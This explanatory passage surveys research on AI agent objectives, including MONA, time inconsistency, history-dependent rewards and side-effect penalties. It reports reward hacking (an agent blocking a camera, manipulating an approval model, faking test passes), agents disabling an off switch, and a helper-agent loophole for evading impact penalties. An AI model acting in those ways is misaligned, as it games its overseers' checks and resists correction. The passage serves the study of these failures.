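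The third task was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. MONA agents pushed in one box as intended, while agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job at all, but within some range of lookahead it still did so without cheating.

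MONA depends on approval that reflects what the overseer expects rather than what happens. In one variation of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast in the box task and began testing approval models that learn. It warns that the more approval depends on results, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. This creates a tradeoff, because overseers normally improve their judgment by seeing results.

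The method doesn't stop tricks that need only one step. The test-writing model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with help from a move that looked like a blunder to expert players. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a system trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. In Go, that would only hurt performance, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is imperfect, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the scoring, and the overseer can't tell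 which. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring should come first.

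## Can an agent pursue a history-dependent objective consistently over time?

An agent can follow a history-dependent objective consistently if it remembers the part of the past that the objective depends on. If it replans at every step and forgets what came before, it may keep abandoning plans it thought were best. Economists trace the study of such reversals to Robert Strotz, who showed in 1955 that people can depart from their own plans just because time has passed, without learning anything new.

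### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

The simplest case of time inconsistency doesn't involve history. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an agent that divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. Economists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. On Tuesday the agent will choose between 16 units of money that day and 30 on Wednesday.

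| Day of judgment | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | The agent prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 | Take the 16 |

An agent can take a payment of 16 on Tuesday or wait for 30 on Wednesday. If delaying a reward from today until tomorrow halves its value, but delaying it from tomorrow until the day after reduces its value by only a third, the agent plans on Monday to wait, then takes the 16 on Tuesday. With a constant discount factor γ, each day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. If γ is 0.6, the two payments are worth 9.6 and 10.8 on Monday, then 16 and 18 on Tuesday, so the agent waits as planned.

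Miller and Yampolskiy point out that rationality, as economists define it, doesn't require a constant discount factor. They argue that if the preferences of an artificial general intelligence emerged unpredictably from its code, those preferences would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting are. This argument has the same weakness as counting possible reward functions, since developers don't choose discount functions at random, and reinforcement learning usually builds in a constant γ.

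An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its change of mind and can prevent it. A *naive* agent expects to carry out its current plan. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want later and plans accordingly. A *precommitted* agent binds itself to a plan at the start.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) illustrates the difference with a task that an agent can put off. Suppose a report takes 1 hour to write on Thursday, 1.5 hours on Friday and 2.25 hours on Saturday, the last possible day. To the agent, immediate work feels twice as long as it is.

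| Agent | Reasoning | Writes the report on | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | On Thursday, 2 now or 1.5 tomorrow. On Friday, 3 now or 2.25 tomorrow. | Saturday | 2.25 |
| Sophisticated | On Thursday, 2 now or 2.25 on Saturday, because it knows it would put the work off again on Friday. | Thursday | 1 |
| Precommitted | On Thursday, Friday looks best at 1.5, so it makes that binding. | Friday | 1.5 |

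The precommitted agent spends longer on the report than the sophisticated one, but it follows the plan it most preferred on Thursday. Foresight doesn't always help. If the deadline is Friday, the sophisticated agent compares 2 hours now with 1.5 tomorrow and waits, as the naive one does.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove general worst-case results for these agents. When agents inflate immediate costs by a factor of b, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The ranking reverses when the agents collect rewards instead of incurring costs. A naive agent gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share of it.

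Sophisticated plans are harder to compute than ordinary ones, because the agent has to predict when it would later abandon a plan. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, treat the agent at each date as a separate player in a game and work backwards from the last step. They prefer this to precommitment for an agent acting on a person's behalf, because a plan fixed at the start may not suit later circumstances.

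An agent that can edit its own preferences has another remedy. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could divide by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the edit. If it makes the edit on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, exactly as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30. The agent is consistent because its objective now depends on when it made the edit.

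### Stationary, invariant and consistent

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that people often confuse. All three concern preferences between payments on different dates.

- *Stationarity*: on any one day, delaying both payments by the same amount doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- *Time invariance*: the person's preferences depend on how far away the payments are, whatever today's date is.
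- *Time consistency*: the person's preference between two payments on fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third, but an agent can have just one of them.

| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, after Monday's edit | No | No | Yes |
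| γ is 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 from Tuesday | Yes | No | No |

Halevy asked students in Vancouver to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. In one set, the earlier payment was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. Four weeks later, the students made the second set of choices again, this time with the earlier payment immediate. The main analysis covered 117 students, and a second version covered 59. More than half were time-consistent, though about a quarter of those had preferences that weren't stationary. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so a special attraction to immediate money can't explain their change of mind. One explanation Halevy offers is that they hadn't fully anticipated how much they would need cash.

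The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which someone's preferences about drinking wine aren't stationary, yet the person never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. Preferences that depend on the past can be consistent in the same way. In the earlier habit example, the best division of 18 units over three periods was about 4.1, 4.9 and 8.9. After consuming 4.1, an agent that remembers this will still find 4.9 and 8.9 best. If it forgets and plans as though it had no habit, it will switch to about 3.7 and 10.2.

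Lesmana and Pun list habit formation as an example of time inconsistency. That seems right only if the agent leaves the habit out of its state, or judges the whole future by today's habit, as people with projection bias do.

### Hammond's argument

Attitudes to risk can also make an agent change its plans. Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the first two options, and otherwise gets nothing. Beforehand, planning to gamble offers a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, while planning to play safe offers a 25% chance of $3,000. They therefore plan to gamble, but if they reach the choice, they take the guaranteed $3,000.

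These preferences violate the *independence axiom*, one of the four axioms behind expected utility. It requires anyone who prefers X to Y to also prefer a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise in both cases. Here X is the certain $3,000, Y is the gamble, Z is nothing and p is 25%.

In the 1980s, the economist Peter Hammond argued that any agent that ignores the past and is dynamically consistent must obey this axiom. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

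1. The agent prefers X to Y when it faces only that choice.
2. It ignores the past, so it also picks X if it reaches the choice through a lottery that might have given it Z.
3. It is dynamically consistent, so before the lottery it already preferred the plan of picking X.
4. That plan amounts to a chance p of X with Z otherwise, and the alternative to a chance p of Y with Z otherwise. The agent therefore prefers the first mixture, as independence requires.

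Economists call the second step *consequentialism*, though the term has a narrower meaning here than in ethics. The last step also assumes that the agent judges a plan only by the overall probabilities of its results, regardless of how many stages the lottery has. Adding a continuity condition then leads to expected utility. An agent that violates independence must therefore change its plans, pay attention to the past, or care about the stages of a lottery.

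### The mother with one treat

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends taking the past into account when making a choice. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The independence axiom rules out this preference, because if the two results are equally good, a coin toss between them can't be better than either.

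Suppose the daughter wins the toss. The son objects that their mother is back where she started, with one treat and two children, and that she still prefers tossing a coin to choosing. If the mother ignored the past, she would have to agree, and she would toss again after every toss without ever giving out the treat. Instead she replies that the son has had his chance, and gives the treat to his sister.

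The mother is dynamically consistent because she carries out the plan she made before the toss. She rejects the second step of Hammond's argument, since the toss changes what she should do next. Machina argues against assuming that people with preferences like hers will ignore risks that are already over. She only has to remember that a toss took place and who won it.

A defender of independence can reply that the story describes the outcomes too coarsely. "The daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" might be worth 1 to the mother, and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her" only 0.8. The mother then maximises expected utility and violates no axiom. This reply is correct, but it means that independence constrains behaviour much less. If outcomes can include their own history, an agent can satisfy independence with any history-dependent objective that gives each trajectory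 a score, including the one in Shah's construction that fits any behaviour.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues for dropping the axiom instead, comparing it to Euclid's fifth postulate. Without the axiom, an agent can still rank its options and choose consistently, but it need not maximise expected utility. Redescribing the outcomes is usually more convenient for a designer, because most training algorithms maximise an expected score.

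### What memory does to a money pump

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, even though it accepts each one willingly. The hyperbolic agent is easy to exploit this way. Suppose it holds a claim to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it pays a trader 1 unit to exchange the claim for 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it pays another 0.5 to reverse the exchange, leaving it with its original 16, less 1.5 in fees. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

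The mother is not in this danger, because a trader could charge her a penny for each new toss only if she kept forgetting the last one. If Hammond's second step is optional, the threat of a money pump gives her a reason to remember the toss, but no reason to become indifferent between tossing and choosing.

Memory also protects agents that can't compare every pair of options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and adding $10 to either wouldn't give it one. It starts with Rome plus $10, swaps that for Oslo, then swaps Oslo for Rome without the $10. It has no objection to either swap, yet it has lost $10. To prevent this, the agent can refuse anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Rome plus $10, it would refuse Rome alone and keep Oslo.

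The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if those preferences contain no cycles and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own responses. If the offers come as a surprise, it may still lose out because it did not foresee them. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can use its memory to decide when to stop trading, but stopping means refusing something it prefers to what it has.

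These cases weaken the argument that capable agents must end up maximising expected utility. The usual money pumps work on agents that consider each offer without regard to their earlier choices, and a capable agent is unlikely to do that.

### One day of play

Combining two objectives that are each consistent over time can also make an agent inconsistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

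| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same answer the next day, so an agent that replans daily plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

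The combined agent behaves much like a hyperbolic one. The two discount weights average 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43 over the first four days. Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow reduces its value by 30%, but delaying it from the third day to the fourth reduces its value by only 19%.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. No way of combining objectives can meet all of the following conditions while looking only at the current state and the future:

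- Each objective and the combination obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, so is the combination.
- Every objective can affect the combined ranking.
- The method works for any set of objectives, including those with different discount factors.

The proof needs at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that the axioms and the indifference condition require the combined value to be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Today, the agent discounts each objective's value tomorrow by that objective's own factor, so it ranks tomorrow's plans by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, it ranks the same plans by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if γ₁ = γ₂.

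Letting the weights change with history fixes this inconsistency. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from play but lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 from work, so the agent works, as it planned to. To do this, the agent only has to add one number per objective to its state.

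This consistency is rather rigid. In ten days, the weight of play falls to about 0.3% of its original level relative to work. If a couple shared a household robot, the less patient member's preferences would lose weight in the same way. Pitis therefore suggests mixing some of the original weights back in at each step, so that the first day's plan gradually has less influence. In an example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, keeping 90% of the accumulated weights at each step leads it to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. This plan scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 by the first day's standards, though that doesn't show whether those standards should have so much influence.

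### The smallest sufficient memory

Pitis's agent needs to remember one number for each objective, but a designer with some other history-dependent objective has to work out what the agent should remember. Haskell starts with complete histories and merges those the agent doesn't need to distinguish. Two histories merge if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the remaining steps has the same value after both, and these conditions still hold after any identical next step.

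In the shared drive example, the agent might treat all histories in which the colleague agreed to the deletion as the same, whatever messages it sent in between. It can treat histories in which the colleague refused the same as those in which nobody asked only if the difference never matters later. If the colleague minds being asked twice, asking after a refusal has a lower value than asking for the first time, so the agent must remember the refusal.

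Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate plans step by step. Any other adequate memory makes at least the same distinctions. The test compares the values of plans as well as their ranking, so it may distinguish two histories even if the agent would act identically after both. A planner also needs to know which actions are available, which can require more memory.

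The theorem applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps and relies on six axioms:

- The agent can compare any two combinations of a past and a future plan, and its preferences contain no cycles.
- Small changes to a history or a plan don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- If one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it is at least as good now (dynamic consistency).
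- At the last step, preferences match the final score for the whole history.
- More consumption now is better if the value of the future stays the same.
- The amount consumed now doesn't change how the agent ranks risky futures whose possible values are the same.

A technical assumption also ensures that every risky future is worth as much as some certain one. The assumptions don't include independence, which Haskell's agents can do without because they evaluate lotteries stage by stage, contrary to the last step of Hammond's argument. In the $3,000 example, such an agent would consider the later choice first, see that it would take the safe option there, and plan to do so from the beginning. It could still prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 if a single draw determined the outcome.

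### Tasks that step rewards cannot express

Researchers call the step rewards of an additive objective *Markov rewards*. For any fixed policy that assigns one action to each state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. Markov rewards fail to meet this standard on most tasks of three kinds.

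When a task has several objectives, a Markov reward can express only a fixed weighted sum of their separate rewards. It can't generally give one objective absolute priority over another, or require a minimum level of safety before counting anything else. It also can't maximise the lower of two totals, because the best action then depends on which total is lower so far.

A designer who wants caution may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring each outcome by the square root of its total reward gives this preference, since the certain reward scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. No Markov reward on the original states can reproduce this scoring for every policy. If the state also includes the total reward so far, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the total's square root.

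Some tasks concern what the agent could do. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Whether the agent complies depends partly on paths it never takes, so a record of what it did isn't enough to check compliance.

Designers can add memory to a reward in several ways. One is a *reward machine*, which has a finite set of memory states, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. For the shared drive, two states are enough. The machine starts in "no permission", where a deletion loses points, and moves to "permission" when the colleague says yes. Designers can also use *linear temporal logic* to write a rule about the whole trajectory with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example "delete nothing until the colleague agrees". The agent's score is then the probability that it satisfies the rule.

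Subramani and colleagues show that temporal rules and reward machines can each express objectives that the other can't. A temporal rule is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't rank an on-time report above a late one and a late one above none. A reward machine can. But a tiny change in behaviour can only produce a tiny change in a reward machine's score, so it can't capture some long-term goals. Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a report each day, forever, and another never sends it. The first will eventually send it with probability 1, so the rule "eventually send the report" scores them 1 and 0. With ordinary discounting, a reward machine would score them almost the same.

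### What memory costs

Adding history to an objective makes an agent more consistent if the agent changed its plans because that history was missing, as with the mother's toss, the date of the hyperbolic agent's edit and the weights for work and play. It makes an agent less consistent if the objective depends on a part of the past that the agent can't see. A reward machine that tracks permission is little use to an agent that sees only the list of files. A language model that summarises a long conversation to save space may leave out the colleague's refusal, and then make a new plan to delete the file.

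More memory also makes learning harder. Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so twenty of them can multiply it by about a million. Pitis's single number for each objective needs little memory by comparison, and so does a reward machine with two memory states. A designer can track a few permissions or running totals exactly, but usually not everything that happened.

The alternatives to memory have their own dangers. An agent that knows it will change its mind has a reason to restrict its future choices. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its future self's intelligence, resources or access to information so that this later self would trust the old plan. For an AI system working for other people, keeping an accurate record seems much safer.

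As with the log on the shared drive, though, the agent may gain by changing the record. The edited hyperbolic agent needs to know how many days have passed since Monday. Miller and Yampolskiy consider the possibility that a future self could influence this number by travelling close to the speed of light, so that less time passed for it. If the number is stored on a server the agent can reach, editing it would be much easier.

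## Do trajectory objectives prevent irreversible side effects?

A reliable record helps an agent keep to its plan, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more later have a reason to be cautious about such losses and favour choices they can still change.

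Suppose developing a valley is irreversible and pays its owner 10 in each of two periods. A preserved valley earns nothing in the first period. In the second, it is worth 36 if it turns out to contain a rare species, which has probability one half, and nothing otherwise. Before the second period begins, the owner learns whether the species is there.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 + 10 = 20 |
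| Preserve for good | ½ × 36 = 18 |
| Wait, then choose | ½ × 36 + ½ × 10 = 23 |

An owner who compares only the first two plans will develop the valley at once and give up 3 on average. Waiting is worth 5 more than preserving for good, and economists call this difference the *quasi-option value*. It is the gain from being able to act on the news, so it disappears if the news comes too late. An owner who expects to learn nothing before the second period should develop immediately.

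The cost of undoing a step also matters. If the owner could restore a developed valley at a cost of k, developing first and restoring it if the species turned up would be worth 10 + ½ × (36 − k) + ½ × 10 = 33 − k/2. This is better than waiting whenever k is less than 20. A rule that only sorts actions into reversible and irreversible ones would not account for this cost.

An ordinary sum of expected values favours waiting because the landowner's objective includes the 36, so no special penalty for irreversible acts is needed. An agent that earned points only for development would start now, since that would collect 20 and waiting would collect 10. Similarly, an agent told to free up space on a shared drive gains nothing by keeping a file that somebody may need next month, unless its objective gives that file some value. Nobody can list everything that people might need later, so researchers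 have looked for a general rule that makes an agent careful with things its objective leaves out.

### A penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form of such a rule. At each step, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁, s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the price of a deviation.

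Trajectory objectives can penalize irreversible changes instead of banning them, because some tasks require irreversible steps. An agent crossing a room can walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for the detour and 10 for breaking anything, and gains 50 for the omelette. It then walks round the vase and still breaks the eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much people wanted it.

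The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure of deviation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline as a reference point, though people's reference points come from habit or expectation rather than from a designer's choice.

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can fail in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for that loss takes the dish away. They call this *interference*, and an agent that blocked a colleague's deletion script would also be interfering.

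The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent loses 2 points for each step at which the world differs from the baseline, so over an episode of 20 steps it would lose nearly 40 points by keeping the vase safe. It scores higher by *offsetting*, which here means collecting the 50 points and then putting the vase back to break, so that the world matches the baseline again.

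The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from Turner's work, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on just its last step. The agent then loses 2 points only once for saving the vase. A step later, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent would gain nothing by putting it back.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the customer's food | Agent saves the vase |
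| Inaction from the start | Agent leaves the food alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| Inaction on the last step | Agent leaves the food alone | Agent saves the vase |

Comparing only the next step would miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline, so the comparison finds no difference. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting from the actual state and one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

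Irreversible damage by definition remains at the end, so an outcome objective can penalize it, but the final state may not show who caused it. An outcome objective that penalizes missing sushi gives the agent a reason to take the customer's dish, and one that compares the final state with the result of inaction gives it a reason to let the vase break. The stepwise penalty avoids both problems because it applies to the agent's own action. It is also an additive objective, because the current state and action determine both what happens and what would have happened otherwise.

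### How much damage?

The simplest measure of deviation is *unreachability*. Let R(x, y) be the largest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps from state x to state y. If the agent can never reach y from x, R is 0. The penalty is 1 − R(current state, baseline). If γ is 1, reversible changes incur no penalty, however long they take to undo.

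Unreachability can't tell one broken vase from a hundred, because either makes the baseline impossible to reach and costs the maximum of 1. Two other measures try to capture the size of the loss:

- *Relative reachability* averages max(R(baseline, x) − R(current state, x), 0) over all states x. It asks how much harder each state has become to reach.
- *Attainable utility* averages |V(baseline) − V(current state)| over a set of reward functions, where V is the most reward the agent could collect under each one.

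In a simple example, a drive holds three files and has no backup. The agent can delete files but not recreate them, and γ is 1. The drive has eight possible states, one for each combination of files. The agent can reach all eight from the full drive, four after one deletion, two after two deletions, and one when the drive is empty. For attainable utility, the designer supplies one reward function per file, worth 1 if the agent can still keep that file and 0 otherwise.

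| Files deleted | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, the penalty for the first deletion is 0.5, but the third adds only 0.125. This is rather worrying in a safety measure, because an agent that has already done some damage faces little penalty for doing more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Attainable utility penalizes each deletion equally here only because the designer specified the files. Both remedies require some of the work that a general penalty was supposed to avoid.

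Relative reachability also ignores gains, so no improvement can make up for a loss, as in extreme loss aversion. Attainable utility, in the form above, penalizes gains too, because an increase in what the agent can do may mean that it has acquired power. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an off switch was due to end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with either measure disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted changes in both directions. However, counting both also penalizes the agent for improvements that people want.

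### Results from small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on small grids, using a simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Besides the sushi and vase tasks, they included one in which a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it.

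| Measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Corners the box | Corners the box | Corners the box |
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Usually lets the vase break | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Usually lets the vase break | Passes all three |

Unreachability fails the box test because neither push can be undone exactly. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive a penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter one. One version of relative reachability, which counted only losses and set γ to 1, passed all three tests with the ordinary inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it receives no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

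On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the bad one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The worst penalties reduced both scores to 0. A penalty clearly improved the score only with the box, where the agent without one scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β, the penalty's weight, separately for every penalty and grid, choosing the value that worked best by the designer's true preferences. A designer who could measure those preferences so easily would have little need for the penalty. The experiments were meant to test which incentives each formula creates, and they are good evidence about that, but they don't show that anyone could choose β correctly in practice.

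### Objections to the baseline and the measure

Doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if nobody steers. Spilling coffee on the seats is no worse than a crash, so an agent judged against doing nothing can spill it without penalty. Following the road would be a better default, but it's hard to say what the equivalent is for tasks in general.

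Later work often lets the designer choose the default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's proposal to judge performance against an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes an action by β times its rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer can specify the reference action or take it from an existing policy. In medicine, for example, the reference for surgery might be a less invasive treatment.

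*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, calls a result unintended only if, among other things, nobody asked for it and a careful, competent agent could have finished the task without it. This condition doesn't rely on a comparison with inaction, and it gives the right answer about both the coffee and the eggs. No formula over states can settle what a careful agent could have done, so somebody has to judge it, but that judgment is much closer to what people mean by a side effect.

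The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to repair its damage. Suppose an agent switches off the nightly backup to move some large files. It is penalized at once for the losses that could follow. Switching the backup on again would offset the harm, as the owner wants, but it only improves on the new baseline, which already includes those losses. The agent therefore gets no credit if the measure ignores gains and a further penalty if the measure counts them. The two simulated futures also assume that the agent will do nothing more, so an agent that plans to restore the backup in an hour gets the same penalty as one that doesn't.

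*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that attainable utility and a related method preserve the agent's own options rather than other people's. For example, an agent could move every file on the shared drive into a folder that only it can open. With γ = 1, relative reachability would impose no penalty, because the agent could still produce any arrangement of files, but the colleague would have lost access to all of them. The paper instead proposes a veto on actions that would harm the person in the system's care.

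In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described how a second agent could make this loophole much larger. The first agent builds a helper that pursues the task without any penalty and keeps the first agent's abilities exactly where they would have been if the first agent had done nothing. The measured change is then zero, whatever the helper does to the world.

The designer could also measure what the affected people can still do. This would catch the private folder and probably most helpers, but it requires a model of those people and their abilities. For software agents, the owner can also attribute all of a helper program's actions to the agent that launched it. This is practical on one server, where the owner can record which program started which, but it fails if the agent persuades an outside person or company to act for it.

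The amount of computation is also an obstacle. Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states and a simulator to work out the baseline. If each file on a drive can be present or deleted, just 20 files give about a million possible states and about a trillion pairs.

### What became of the penalties

In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed a successor that rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. To prevent interference, it counts only tasks that would also have been possible under a default course of action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) reuses the stepwise baseline with several imagined value functions and penalizes only changes for the worse.

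*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. The paper identifies three obstacles to using the original method: it requires computing the best possible value for each reward function, it has no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. The adapted method replaces the value functions with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as deferring to a human.

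The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty during use. After each step with a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, it changes the weight by η(ℓ − α), where α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.95η and a harmless step lowers it by 0.05η, so the changes balance when one step in twenty does harm. Overman and Bayati report that actual rates of harm came close to the targets in a modified coding benchmark and a set of text games.

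This approach is useful for mistakes that an owner can count and tolerate. It is much less reassuring for actions like deleting the only copy of something, because the penalty rises only after a harmful step and the guarantee applies to the long-run average.

Training with a penalty alone can make an agent useless, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. The penalty also doesn't specify which side effects the task requires. *RLVP* (2026) combines a penalty on the path with a reward for the outcome, and removing the outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every repetition. The method worked consistently only when training also gave credit for following the rules and included demonstrations of how to do the task properly.

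Companies that build language models also state the aim in words. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit harm from mistakes in carrying out a task. In a later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Neither statement specifies a baseline or a measure of deviation, so the model has to infer what a user would object to.

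Another approach is to label the tools. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, count a tool as destructive if nobody can take back its consequences. Sending an email qualifies because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Their office simulator then checks a short list of rules by replaying everything the agent did:

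- A destructive call needs the user's prior confirmation.
- The agent must not repeat an action that would then happen twice.
- Before changing something, the agent must read its current state.

Under these rules, the score depends on the run's history, as it does with the rule about deleting a file only after the colleague agrees. No human or language model has to grade the run, because the labels and the transcript are enough to determine whether the agent complied.

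Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 deletions or sends without confirmation on the standard test tasks. Training on correct examples raised its task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. But its habit of asking first was partly tied to particular tools, and it lost much of that habit when the tools were new. Including the labels in the tool descriptions helped only a little. Adding examples of mistakes to avoid didn't improve the results further, which fits the finding in *RLVP* that agents need to see the right path as well as a penalty for the wrong one.

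### Do current agents know when to stop?

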